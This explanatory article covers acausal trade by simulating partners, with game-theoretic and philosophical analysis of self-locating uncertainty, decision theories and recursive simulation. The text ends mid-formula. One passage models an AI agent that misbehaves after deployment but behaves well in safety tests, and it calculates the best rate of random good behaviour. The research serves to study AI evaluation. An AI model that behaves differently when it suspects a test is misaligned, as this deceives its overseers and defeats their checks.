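# Acausal trade by simulating possible partners

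## What it means to trade by simulation

Acausal trade is an exchange of benefits between agents who cannot affect or signal to each other. They might live in galaxies so far apart that light will never cross between them, or in separate universes. Each agent does something the other would want because it predicts that the other will do likewise. One way to make this prediction is to simulate the other agent by running its decision process on a computer and observing what it does.

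Suppose that civilization A wants animals everywhere to live well, while civilization B wants paperclips of a kind it finds beautiful. A could turn some spare metal into paperclips with little loss to its own aims, and B could as easily look after some animals. A simulates B and finds B tending animals, because B's own simulation of A shows A making paperclips. So A makes the paperclips. B reasons the same way, and each civilization gets more of what it values than it would have alone, though neither ever sees what the other has done for it. *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, describes a larger-scale trade between two superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than any human). One wants to protect all sentient beings and the other wants paperclips. The paperclip-maker spares a small civilization in its own universe, and in exchange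 the protector makes paperclips out of an uninhabited star.

The *counterparty* is the possible partner in such a trade, whether known or only thought to exist. The *simulator* runs the simulation, and the *simulated party* is the agent whose decision the simulation reproduces. When both sides simulate, each civilization is both a simulator and a simulated party. An *instance* is one run of an agent's decision process, so B may have two instances, the original in its own world and another inside A's computer.

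### The five steps

From A's side the trade runs as follows.

1. A supposes a counterparty. It starts from what it knows about physics and about how life and intelligence arise, and works out what other civilizations might exist. The result is a description of B full enough to run, with some probability that anything like B is real.
2. A simulates B. Into this step go the description, a good deal of computing power, and B's circumstances, including the chance that someone is simulating B. Out comes a record of what the simulated B does.
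3. A reads off B's values and B's policy. The record shows what B wants, what B could do for animals, and under what conditions B does it. The conditions matter most. If B would tend animals whatever A did, A could enjoy the benefit for nothing, and if B would never tend them, no number of paperclips would help. A is looking for a B whose help hangs on what B expects of A.
4. A applies a conditional policy, a rule such as "do what they want only if the simulation shows them doing what I want". The rule and the reading of B go in, and a decision comes out.
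5. A pays. It spends metal and energy, and gets paperclips for which it has no use. Nothing arrives in return, and A's only ground for thinking that animals somewhere are better off is the simulation it ran.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) describes a similar conditional policy in a more practical setting. Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. If Bobble cooperates, they split a profit of $50,000. But Bobble may have told the AI to fake a malfunction and steal the whole $150,000. Bobble then shares part of the AI's source code, and for $7,000 Alice can hire a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox. If she pays for the run, the only sensible policy is to trust Bobble if and only if the simulated AI cooperates. Alice knows that Bobble exists and has code from it to run, whereas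 A has to work out B from first principles.

A simulates B only to find out whether the paperclips are worth making. People new to the subject sometimes think the simulation is itself what A gives B in the trade. A questioner in the forum thread *Acausal trade confuses me. Is the following right?* suggested something close to this, that humanity should simulate agents who would value being simulated and would simulate humans back. Someone replied that humans should instead give another agent what it wants if that agent would, in other conditions, give humans what they want.

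The steps so far don't settle how many paperclips A should make for how many animals. Alexander proposes holding the negotiation inside the simulations. He imagines two players in separate rooms, each with a supercomputer that runs a perfect simulation of the other's brain. When one player thinks of an offer, the other player's simulation of that brain has the same thought, so the offer has in effect arrived. The first player can then run the other's brain to find out whether it accepts. Both rooms hold copies of both brains, so the same negotiation happens in each and reaches the same terms. In this scenario, neither player needs to trust the other, since each can check. But this requires perfect simulations, and a civilization guessing at another across an unbridgeable distance will have something much less accurate.

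Trading this way also makes sense only for an agent that cares about what happens outside its own neighbourhood. A, for example, has to care about animals it will never meet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014) that an AI that values only the paperclips it makes itself may have nothing to gain from acausal trade, because no partner elsewhere could make anything it wants.

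### The running example

The difficulty is easier to see if the trade is reduced to a single choice on each side. Each side can cooperate, by making a little of what the other side values, or defect, by keeping its resources. Suppose a side that cooperates loses c = 1 unit of value and the other side gains b = 3. There are four possible outcomes.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
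| A defects | A gets 3, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If both cooperate, each gains b = 3 and gives up c = 1, for a net gain of b − c = 2. If only one cooperates, the cooperator loses 1 and the defector gains 3.

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Either way, A gets 1 more by defecting, because it keeps what it would have given up to cooperate. The same is true for B, so two agents who reason this way both defect and get 0, when they could each have had 2 by cooperating.

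This is a prisoner's dilemma, the game that theorists most often use to study why cooperation fails. The version with b and c is common in the biology of cooperation, in papers such as *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* and *Strict or Graduated Punishment?*, and is a dilemma whenever b > c > 0. It is "one-shot" because A and B play it once, so neither can punish a defection later or build up a reputation, the two things that keep much of ordinary trade honest.

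The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two prisoners and a prosecutor, but the game fits trade at least as well. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each must decide whether to hand over a cap without knowing what the other will do. If each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3, then keeping both caps is worth 4, a successful swap 3, no swap 1, and ending up with no cap 0. Subtracting the 1 that each started with gives 3, 2, 0 and −1, which are the payoffs in the table for A and B, who face the same choice as Bill and Rose but have no way to meet.

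### Two views of what makes a choice rational

The argument for defecting relied on the assumption that A's choice has no effect on B's. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is enough to justify defecting. *Causal decision theory* is the view that one should choose an act based on what it would cause. *Evidential decision theory* is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best evidence of good outcomes, including evidence about similar agents elsewhere.

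The two views disagree when the players think alike. Suppose A believes there is a 90 percent chance that B will choose as A does. An evidential reasoner treats A's choice as evidence about B's, so cooperating has an expected value of 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7, and defecting has an expected value of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. A causal reasoner holds that B will cooperate with some probability q that A's choice cannot change. Cooperating is then worth 3q − 1 and defecting is worth 3q, so defecting is better by 1 whatever the value of q. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* discusses the extreme case of "psychological twins", two isolated players who know that they think alike. It describes cooperation between them as auspicious but not efficacious, meaning that it is a sign of a good outcome but does not help produce it.

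Most of the dispute has been over Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick put into print in 1969. A chooser can take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box holding $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the chooser to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected the chooser to take both. Evidential decision theory favours taking one box, even if the predictor is not very good. At 51 percent accuracy, one box is worth $510,000 on average and two boxes $491,000. Causal decision theory favours taking both, because the choice can't change what is already in the opaque box. The question is still open after more than half a century. It bears on acausal trade because a predictor that rewards a choice it expects is acting much like B, which tends animals for an A that it expects to make paperclips.

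A causal reasoner would see the fifth step of the trade as waste. A has already simulated B and seen it cooperate. Making paperclips now leaves A worse off by 1 and changes nothing in B's world, so A would do better to keep its metal. But B is simulating A, and if A would keep the metal, an accurate simulation would show that.

### Full simulations and rough models

A prediction can come from a full simulation or a rough model. A *full simulation* runs the counterparty's decision process step by step, so that whatever considerations move the original also move the simulated party. A *rough model* predicts the decision from general patterns, without running that process. For example, A might reason that civilizations that survive long enough to build large computers tend to keep bargains.

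Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, distinguishes two kinds of predictor in Newcomb's problem. The first uses statistical patterns that link a person's choice to their age, school grades, place of birth and perhaps some brain measurements. Neal argues that such a predictor could exist with present technology and would be right often enough for the two decision theories to recommend different choices. The second kind is nearly perfect. Neal thinks this is possible only if the predictor accurately simulates the person's thoughts, which present technology can't do and perhaps no technology ever could.

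Whether a predictor uses a simulation or a table of statistics affects what the chooser can know, as well as how accurate the prediction is. On a functionalist view of consciousness (roughly, that a mind is what its processes do, whatever they run on), Neal's simulated chooser is conscious and has the same experience as the real one. Someone deciding how many boxes to take therefore can't tell whether they are the real chooser or the simulated one. This uncertainty doesn't arise when the predictor uses only statistics, because then there is no simulated chooser they could be.

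Philosophers call this kind of ignorance *self-locating uncertainty*. It means not knowing which instance one is, even if one knows everything else about the world. *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) distinguishes uncertainty about what the world is like from uncertainty about one's own place or time in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* retells an example from the philosopher John Perry, in which an amnesiac named Rudolf Lingens is lost in the Stanford library. Lingens reads a biography of Rudolf Lingens and a detailed account of the library. He could learn every fact in both books and still not know that he is the man in the biography.

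A simulated B may know all about its own world and A's, including that A is running exactly one simulation of B, and still not know whether it is the original or the simulation. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) distinguish this from the familiar worry that humans live in a simulation. Humans who found out that they did would have to change their whole picture of the world, whereas the agents in the paper's model already know how the world works and lack only their position in it. The uncertainty lasts as long as the simulated party's situation looks just like the original's, a condition known as *indistinguishability*. If a simulated B could spot a flaw in its surroundings, it would know it was simulated, and it might then behave quite differently from the B that A wants to learn about.

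### Where the idea came from

Acausal trade grew out of attempts to justify cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In 1983 Douglas Hofstadter coined the term "superrationality" for the idea that players who reason alike should expect to choose alike, and should therefore cooperate. Acausal trade doesn't require such similarity. The two sides may have different minds and goals, and may not even know that the other exists, so long as each can predict the other well enough. By March 2012 the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion forum on rationality and AI, had an entry on the idea, which the EA Forum's *Acausal trade* credits to Joshua Fox and others.

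The first detailed account of trade by simulation appeared in fiction at about the same time. In Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, reposted on Slate Star Codex in 2017 and written about five years earlier, an AI called 9-tsiak wakes in the core of a galaxy. Because the universe is already 12.8 billion years old, 9-tsiak concludes that it is almost certainly not the first superintelligence, and that any rival even a few days older could destroy it. It walls off part of its mind, simulates the older AI it fears, and threatens it with superweapons. The simulated AI replies that it is frightened too. Only one superintelligence can be the oldest, and even that one would have thought on waking that it was very unlikely to be first, so every new AI negotiates as if it were surrendering to an older one. The simulated AI proposes that whichever of them turns out stronger should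 protect the weaker one's values. Each would give up a little if it won, in exchange for not being destroyed if it lost. 9-tsiak accepts, and also promises to leave alone any planet whose inhabitants might one day build a superintelligence.

Four of the five steps are there, from the supposed counterparty to the conditional promise, but the exchange itself is less clearly acausal. A and B will never meet, whereas 9-tsiak expects to meet other AIs one day, and its simulation mainly forecasts how they would react in ordinary causal dealings then.

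Bostrom brought acausal trade into an academic paper in 2014, as a fallback in case humans fail to give a superintelligent AI good values. The proposal is to make the AI want a "cookie", some cheap object such as a particular one-megabyte file, to exist in every Hubble volume (a region about the size of the observable universe). It cannot bake cookies in other Hubble volumes, but alien AIs can, at almost no cost, and in return they gain some influence over what it does at home. Some of them might use that influence on behalf of humans. In the terms of the running example, b is enormous next to c. Suppose the AI controls 100 billion galaxies and otherwise wants only paperclips. With the modest weight that Bostrom puts on cookies, persuading 1 percent of alien AIs to bake one would be worth about 100 million galaxies to it. (Bostrom writes a billion, but the paper's own formula gives a tenth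 of that.)

Later forum writing, such as the 2017 series *Acausal trade*, discussed practical obstacles and what the series calls trade barriers. Since 2023, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer have studied simulation between agents mathematically, using AI agents whose source code others can read instead of distant civilizations. Some people who take acausal agreements seriously don't think simulation is the way to reach them. One criticism is that agents could reach these agreements with fewer resources by proving things about each other.

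## Why a simulated party would cooperate

The causal argument for defecting assumes that B knows it is the original. If A is running an exact simulation of B, two instances of B are thinking the same thoughts, and the decision of the one inside A's computer determines whether A makes any paperclips.

The idea comes from work on Newcomb's problem. Scott Aaronson, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), notes that someone could base the choice of boxes on anything, even the number of letters in the name of a half-forgotten childhood friend. A reliable predictor would therefore need a model of the chooser so detailed that it amounts to a second copy. Since the chooser might be that copy, the choice might affect what is in the boxes by ordinary causation.

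In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider a chooser in Newcomb's problem who has credence 0.5 in being the predictor's simulation. Taking only the opaque box causes the predictor to put $1 million in it if the chooser is simulated, and gives up $1,000 if the chooser is real. Taking one box is therefore better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so causal decision theory recommends it, though it usually recommends taking both. Neal agrees when the predictor uses a simulation, but thinks the chooser should take both boxes when the predictor relies on statistics.

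### The condition for cooperating

Let q be B's credence that it is the simulated instance. Suppose A's policy is to make paperclips only if the simulated B tends animals, and that B cares only about what happens in the real world.

If B is the simulation, cooperating causes A to make paperclips, and the real B gains b. The resources that the simulated B uses up aren't real, so this costs nothing. If B is the original, cooperating has no effect on A and costs c. The expected gain from cooperating is therefore

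q·b − (1 − q)·c,

and B should cooperate if q·b > (1 − q)·c, or equivalently if q > c/(b + c). In the running example, with b = 3 and c = 1, B needs a credence of more than 1/4.

If A runs one simulation and B thinks it is equally likely to be the original or the simulation, then q = 1/2. The expected gain from cooperating is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the condition becomes b > c, which is true of every prisoner's dilemma of this kind. A causal reasoner sure of being the original would lose 1 by cooperating.

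Now suppose A runs n simulations and lets each one control an equal share of the reward, b/n. For example, A might run ten simulations and make a tenth of the paperclips for each one that cooperates. There are n + 1 instances of B, so with equal credence in each, q = n/(n + 1). The expected gain is

[n/(n + 1)] × (b/n) − [1/(n + 1)] × c = (b − c)/(n + 1).

The n in the first term cancels, so the condition is again b > c. More simulations make B more confident that it is in one of them, but each simulation controls less of the reward, and the two effects offset each other exactly. A therefore can't make a bad bargain attractive to B by running more simulations.

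This result assumes that B considers itself equally likely to be any of the instances. If B thought it was twice as likely to be the original as to be any particular simulation, the condition would be b > 2c. The result also assumes that B is certain that A runs the simulations, that B knows how many there are, and that B can't tell from its surroundings which instance it is.

### Agents who have already watched a simulation

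So far we have assumed that A is willing to pay. But if A is a causal reasoner, it will regard paying as a waste once it has seen the simulated B cooperate. Alice profits by trusting an AI money manager that she expects to cooperate, but A needs some other reason to pay.

Kovařík and colleagues show how this can undo cooperation. They imagine two AI agents in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A device takes the agents' source code, simulates them playing each other, and displays the result on a screen. The real agents watch before they choose, and only their choices count. The simulated agents play without such a device. One might hope that each real agent would cooperate after seeing the other's simulation cooperate.

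Real agents that have watched a simulation don't cooperate, because each knows that it is itself real. For such an agent q = 0, so it loses c by cooperating and gains nothing. The simulated agents can work this out, so they know that whatever they do, the real agents will defect. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome in the real interaction, as in a prisoner's dilemma played twice in which only the second round counts.

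The same problem arises if A simulates B but B doesn't simulate A. B may be unsure whether it is real, but A knows that it is real, so B has no reason to expect A to reciprocate unless A has somehow bound itself to its policy. Kovařík and colleagues avoid the problem by letting simulated agents watch simulations too, so that watching a simulation no longer proves that an agent is real.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

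The philosopher Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004) contains an argument for why B should give each instance equal credence. Elga imagines Dr. Evil in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never sends false messages. The message says that the Force has created a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment, so Dup is reading the same message. If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well, and otherwise it will torture him.

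Elga thinks Dr. Evil should now consider himself exactly as likely to be Dup as to be Dr. Evil, and should surrender. This follows from a principle Elga calls INDIFFERENCE, which says that similar centred worlds deserve equal credence. A centred world is a possible world with one individual and one time marked in it, and so describes someone's situation completely. Two centred worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the marked individuals can't tell their situations apart.

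INDIFFERENCE applies only within a single possible world. It doesn't require people to give even odds to being a brain in a vat, because a world in which they are one is a different possible world from the one they believe in. For the same reason, it governs how B should divide its credence among the instances in a world where A runs simulations, but not how likely B should think it is that A exists or runs them.

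Elga defends the principle with the case of a man named Al. Researchers duplicate Al while he sleeps, and he and the duplicate wake in states that neither can tell apart. Elga adds a coin toss that has a 10 percent chance of heads and no effect on the duplication. He makes three claims about what Al should believe on waking.

1. His credence in heads should be 10 percent.
2. If he learned that he was Al, it should still be 10 percent, because the coin had no bearing on who he is.
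3. If he learned only that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, it should again be 10 percent.

For the third claim, Elga imagines a variant in which only one of the two wakes. The researchers put the duplicate in a coma if the coin lands heads, and Al if it lands tails. Elga holds that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin, and so should still give heads a probability of 10 percent.

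By the second claim, "Al and tails" is nine times as likely as "Al and heads". By the third, so is "duplicate and tails". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally likely and get 45 percent each. "Al and heads" gets 5 percent, which leaves 5 percent for "duplicate and heads". Al should give 50 percent to being Al.

One objection is that Al should trust his memories of being Al as a child. Elga replies that people should usually trust their memories, but not when they know that someone else has the same memories and is wrong. If Al's memories were enough to show that he is Al, then whoever woke in the coma variant should be relieved to have escaped the coma, even if the duplicate was the one who woke.

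### Who has a reason to care

Elga's threat works only on someone who cares what happens to himself, whether he is the original or the duplicate. Suppose Dr. Evil cares only about destroying the real Earth. Surrendering would save him from torture if he is Dup, but it would have no effect on the Earth, and it would ruin his plan if he is Dr. Evil. So he has no reason to surrender, however likely he thinks it is that he is Dup. Kovařík and colleagues make this point about AI agents, whose designers may well want them to care only about the real world.

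In the trade, by contrast, the simulated B's choice affects how many paperclips A makes in the real world. B doesn't have to fear for itself, or even be able to suffer. The trade divides credence in the same way as Elga's argument but relies on a different motive.

If B also cares about its own losses inside the simulation, it loses c by cooperating whether or not it is simulated, so the condition becomes q·b > c. In the running example, q must then be more than 1/3, which is still the case if a single simulation is certain to be run.

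The difference in motive also solves a problem that bothered Elga. Dr. Evil could protect himself in advance by installing hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state of mind as him and each facing torture if it surrenders. He would then probably be one of those brains, so he shouldn't surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions. Elga was uncomfortable that the fate of the Earth could depend on this "brain race".

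If B cares only about the real world, adding copies of B whose choices have no real consequences doesn't change its decision. Suppose someone adds m of these copies when there is already one simulation whose choice matters. B's expected gain from cooperating falls to (b − c)/(m + 2), but it is still positive whenever b > c.

### Objections to equal credence

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, raises several objections to INDIFFERENCE, one of which depends on what counts as evidence. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that someone's evidence is what they know. On this view, a person with hands knows that they have hands, and this evidence rules out being a handless brain with the same experiences. Weatherson doesn't consider the objection devastating, because Elga would reject Williamson's view. But if B reasoned from Williamson's view, it would do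 badly in the trade. The original B would conclude that it was real and defect. The simulated B runs the same process, so it would defect too, and A would make no paperclips.

Another objection is that indistinguishability isn't transitive. Weatherson imagines a thousand duplicates of a student named Dakota in cells whose colours run gradually from green through blue, red and yellow and back to green. Neighbouring cells look the same, so INDIFFERENCE gives them equal credence. These equalities link every cell to every other, so a Dakota in a green cell would have to think it just as likely that her cell was red. Weatherson suggests fixing this by counting two situations as similar only if they are indistinguishable from exactly the same situations. Neighbouring cells don't meet this test.

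Equal credence is harder to maintain with infinitely many duplicates. If each has a serial number, equal credence requires giving each number a probability of zero. But standard probability theory requires these probabilities to add up to one, because every duplicate has some number. The statistician Bruno de Finetti was willing to give up this requirement, known as countable additivity, but Weatherson finds it more plausible than INDIFFERENCE. This matters for trade if the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many simulations of B.

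Weatherson's main objection is that INDIFFERENCE treats uncertainty as if it were risk. Someone betting on a fair roulette wheel faces risk, and has a good reason to give each number the same probability. Someone wondering whether a war will break out in twenty years faces uncertainty, and may have no good reason to choose any particular probability. Weatherson thinks Al faces uncertainty. Symmetry gives Al a reason to treat "I am Al" and "I am the duplicate" alike, but he can do this by giving both the same range of probabilities, such as 0.4 to 0.6 or even 0 to 1.

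Weatherson rejects Elga's claim that Al learns nothing about the coin when he wakes in the coma variant. Suppose Mack rolls a fair die to choose which horse to bet on in a six-horse race, and Jane, who knows nothing about the horses, hears that he won. Before hearing this, her credence that the die landed on two was exactly 1 in 6. Now she knows that it landed on two if and only if horse two won, and she has no idea how likely that was. Similarly, Al learns on waking that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al, so his credence in heads may become as vague as his credence about who he is.

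Elga's argument may also be circular. Given his first two claims, the third is true only if Al is equally likely to be either person. If he were more likely to be Al, waking in the coma variant would be evidence of heads. The coma story may make the third claim more intuitive, but someone who doubts the conclusion has the same reason to doubt that claim.

How much this matters for the trade depends on the size of b relative to c. In the running example, B's expected gain is 4q − 1. If q could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, the gain is between 0.6 and 1.4, so B should cooperate. If q could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain could be as low as −0.2, and the decision depends on how B handles vague probabilities. When b is 99 times c, as it might be in a trade like the one Bostrom describes, B needs only a credence above 1 percent to justify cooperating.

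### Simulations that might not happen

INDIFFERENCE gives q = 1/2 when B is certain that A runs one simulation. In practice B wouldn't be certain, so it would need a further rule. Philosophers usually discuss the choice of rule through the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads they wake her once, and if tails they wake her twice, erasing her memory of the first waking. When she wakes, how likely should she think heads is? "Halvers" say 1/2, because she always knew she would wake. "Thirders" say 1/3, because only one of the three possible wakings follows heads.

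*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives general versions of both rules. Under *generalised thirding*, the probability of being at a particular decision point is the chance of reaching it, divided by the expected number of times the agent faces decisions that look like it. Under *generalised double halving*, the probability of a whole course of events is its original chance, divided by the chance that the agent faces such a decision at least once.

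Cooper and colleagues apply the halver and thirder rules to a predictor that is right 75 percent of the time. The predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor simulates the chooser, and if it lands heads, it fills the box at random. A halver in this position assigns a probability of 1/4 to being the simulation, and a thirder assigns 1/3.

Suppose A simulates B with probability s, and otherwise decides about the paperclips without regard to B's choice. Before B knows anything about whether it is the real B or the simulation, it would want to follow a policy of cooperating if s·b > c, because it would lose c for certain and gain b only if A simulates it.

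| Rule | Credence q in being the simulation | Cooperate if | With b = 3 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirding | s/(1 + s) | s·b > c | s > 1/3 |
| Double halving | s/2 | s·b > (2 − s)·c | s > 1/2 |

The causal thirder cooperates exactly when a policy of cooperating has positive expected value. The causal halver is too cautious and sometimes defects in these cases. If s is 0.4, for example, the policy is worth 0.4 × 3 − 1 = 0.2, but the causal halver defects. Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2015) finds the same pattern in games where the payoffs from separate decisions are added together. In these games, thirders who use causal decision theory always get the highest expected payoff, as calculated before the game, but halvers who use it sometimes don't.

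An evidential reasoner needs halving instead, so this doesn't mean that thirding is correct. An evidential halver treats its choice as evidence that every instance chooses the same, and so arrives at s·b > c directly. An evidential thirder would cooperate too readily. In the running example, it would cooperate whenever s is above 1/5.

A third rule, single halving, fits badly with both theories. Kovařík and colleagues point out that it gives strange answers even for agents with perfect memories. In a game that lasts one or two rounds depending on a fair coin, a player who sees that it is the first round should presumably think a second round 50 percent likely, but single halving gives 1/3.

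### Causal reasoning with imperfect recall

Game theorists have studied *imperfect recall*, in which a player forgets something it once knew, since the 1950s. More recently, computer scientists have applied the idea to agents that may be simulated. They treat the simulated B and the original B as a single player that makes the same decision twice and can't tell which time it is. Tewolde and colleagues define an equilibrium for a causal thirder as a strategy that the player can't improve by changing its action on just one occasion, and for an evidential halver as one that the player can't improve by changing its action on every occasion that looks the same.

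The best strategy, judged from before the game, is always an equilibrium of both kinds, but causal equilibria can also be much worse. Suppose A runs two simulations of B and makes paperclips only if both cooperate. Cooperating is worthwhile for B if it expects its other instances to cooperate, but if it expects them to defect, cooperating in one simulation achieves nothing and cooperating in reality still costs c. Defecting everywhere is therefore a causal equilibrium, although the real B would be better off by b − c if every instance cooperated. An evidential reasoner avoids this equilibrium because it considers changing all its choices at once. A can remove the bad equilibrium by dividing the reward, as in the earlier example with n simulations.

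Both results can be explained with calculus. If B cooperates with probability p in every instance, the value of that policy is a function of p. Tewolde and colleagues show that the slope of this function equals the causal thirder's expected gain from changing its action once, multiplied by the expected number of instances. When A divides the reward, the value of the policy is (b − c)·p and the slope is b − c everywhere, which is the earlier gain of (b − c)/(n + 1) multiplied by n + 1. When A requires two simulations to cooperate, the value is b·p² − c·p. The slope is negative at p = 0, so a causal reasoner who starts by defecting keeps defecting.

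*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) distinguishes between gains that an agent calculates from its current position and gains in the value of the whole game. It argues that the second is the better measure for AI agents. In these examples, the choice of measure affects the size of the gain but not whether there is one.

Cooper and colleagues ask how far a causal reasoner can get by treating any predictor or similar agent as if it were running simulations. In one of their examples, Dorothea faces a prisoner's dilemma with her less decisive twin, Theodora, who cooperates with probability 5/6 if Dorothea is certain to cooperate and 1/6 if Dorothea is certain to defect. If Dorothea's probability of cooperating is in between, Theodora behaves as if she simulated Dorothea three times and then, with probability 5/6, did what the majority of the simulations did. Theodora has to decide twice, so there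 are six simulations, and Dorothea should have credence 1/7 in being the real Dorothea and 6/7 in being a simulation.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might reasonably identify with anything certain to act as it does, including a prediction in someone else's mind. If so, a causal reasoner could cooperate even with a partner that predicts its choice with only a rough model, not a simulation. Neal would disagree, because a statistical prediction contains no one the agent could be.

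Cooper and colleagues prove that a causal reasoner with suitable beliefs can choose the best policy whenever the other agent's behaviour varies smoothly with the reasoner's own. If the other agent's behaviour can change abruptly, as it would for a partner that rewarded cooperation only when it was certain, there may be no reasonable set of beliefs that allows this, and they give cases where none exists.

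Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, apply the theory to safety tests of AI agents. In one example, an agent gets 10 for misbehaving after its developers deploy it and 1 for behaving well, but gets nothing if it misbehaves in a test. There are up to two tests, and each goes ahead with probability 4/5. If the agent behaves well with probability g, its expected payoff is

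(10 − 9g) × (0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²).

Always misbehaving is worth 2 and always behaving well is worth 1. The best strategy is to behave well about 55 percent of the time, which is worth about 2.43. Uncertainty about being in a test therefore makes the agent behave better, but not reliably. Neal reaches a related conclusion about Newcomb's problem, where a chooser facing several unreliable simulations may do best by choosing at random.

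The researchers also compared algorithms on 61 decision problems, including tests of this kind. Finding the best strategy is computationally hard, and a commercial solver found it only for the smaller problems, so the other algorithms searched for causal equilibria instead. These algorithms reached the best value in the examples where the researchers knew it. But the researchers constructed a problem in which the same algorithms reach an equilibrium arbitrarily worse than the best strategy.

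## Simulations inside simulations, and how they end

To find out whether B will tend animals, A has to reproduce everything B's decision depends on, including B's simulation of A. So A's simulated B runs a simulated A, which runs another simulated B, and so on. If both sides follow the rule "run the other and copy what it does", each simulation needs the result of the one inside it, so none ever finishes and the trade never happens.

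A could end the regress by giving the simulated B no means of running simulations. But that brings back the problem of the agents at the screen, who defected because they knew they were real. The regress has to end in a way that leaves every instance unsure whether it is real or simulated.

### Stopping at random

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a fix that takes two lines of code. The setting is a *program game*, in which each player submits a computer program to play the prisoner's dilemma and each program can read the other's source code. Earlier writers had found that a program can safely cooperate with exact copies of itself and defect against everything else. But such a program defects if the other program's code has even one extra space, and two civilizations that have never met are unlikely to write identical code.

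Oesterheld's program, the *ε-grounded FairBot*, responds to what the other program does, regardless of how that program is written. It has two instructions, in which ε is a probability the player chooses.

1. With probability ε, cooperate without looking at the other program.
2. Otherwise, run the other program with this one as its opponent, and do whatever it does.

When two FairBots meet, each run has a chance ε of ending the chain. The probability of exactly k nested runs is (1 − ε)^k × ε, and the mean number is (1 − ε)/ε. If ε is 1 percent, the mean is 99, about half of all chains end before the 69th nested run, and about one in a hundred goes past 458. The run that ends the chain cooperates, and each run above it copies that move, up to the real program. Two FairBots therefore always cooperate, even though each has only a 1 percent chance of cooperating without first simulating the other.

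If the stop is too likely, defecting becomes the better choice. A player who always defects against a FairBot gets b only when the FairBot cooperates blindly, which is worth ε·b on average, while cooperating is worth b − c. Defecting is therefore no better than cooperating as long as ε is at most 1 − c/b, or 2/3 in the running example. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives the same limit for a game that adds 1 to every payoff in the running example. At the limit, the mean number of nested runs is only a half. A smaller ε requires more computing but gives away less to defectors. The note also shows that the chain ends, and cooperation is still an equilibrium, if only one of the two programs has a random stop. So A can end the regress without B's help, although the chains are then about twice as long.

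Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. FairBot does the same within a single decision. Both strategies have the weakness of cooperating with partners who would have cooperated anyway.

In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld says it isn't obvious how bad this is, because a partner that seems to cooperate unconditionally may be part of a test. For example, a player might pick a program at random from a list numbered from 0. Program 0 always cooperates. Each later program simulates the opponent against the program before it, and cooperates only if the opponent cooperates in that simulation. The simulations need no random stop, because the chain ends at program 0. An opponent that exploits program 0 may be inside a simulation run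 by program 1, and would then lose the real player's cooperation.

### A simulation that both sides watch

Two FairBots each run their own chain of simulations, and the two chains usually stop at different depths. Kovařík and colleagues study *recursive joint simulation*, in which both agents watch the same chain.

1. A device tries to simulate the agents' whole situation, including the device itself. The attempt succeeds with probability p.
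2. If the attempt fails, the agents choose at once.
3. If it succeeds, the simulated agents go through the same procedure, and the agents outside watch the result, along with the results of any simulations nested inside it. Then they choose.
4. Only the choices of the real agents count towards anyone's payoff.

The deepest simulation finishes first and the real agents choose last, so the nested simulations resemble a repeated game in which reality is the final round. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this setup is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game in which each round matters p times as much as the one before. The probability that exactly k simulations lie beneath the real agents is p^k × (1 − p). The repeated game assigns the same share of the total payoff to round k + 1, so any pair of strategies earns the same on average in both games. Agents can therefore threaten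 to punish each other, which they can't do in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose A and B both cooperate unless they have seen a defection at some level below. An agent who has seen only cooperation has a probability of 1 − p of being real, in which case defecting saves it c. With probability p it is simulated, and then its defection makes everyone above it defect, so that its real counterpart gets 0 instead of b − c. Cooperating is at least as good if

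p·(b − c) ≥ (1 − p)·c,

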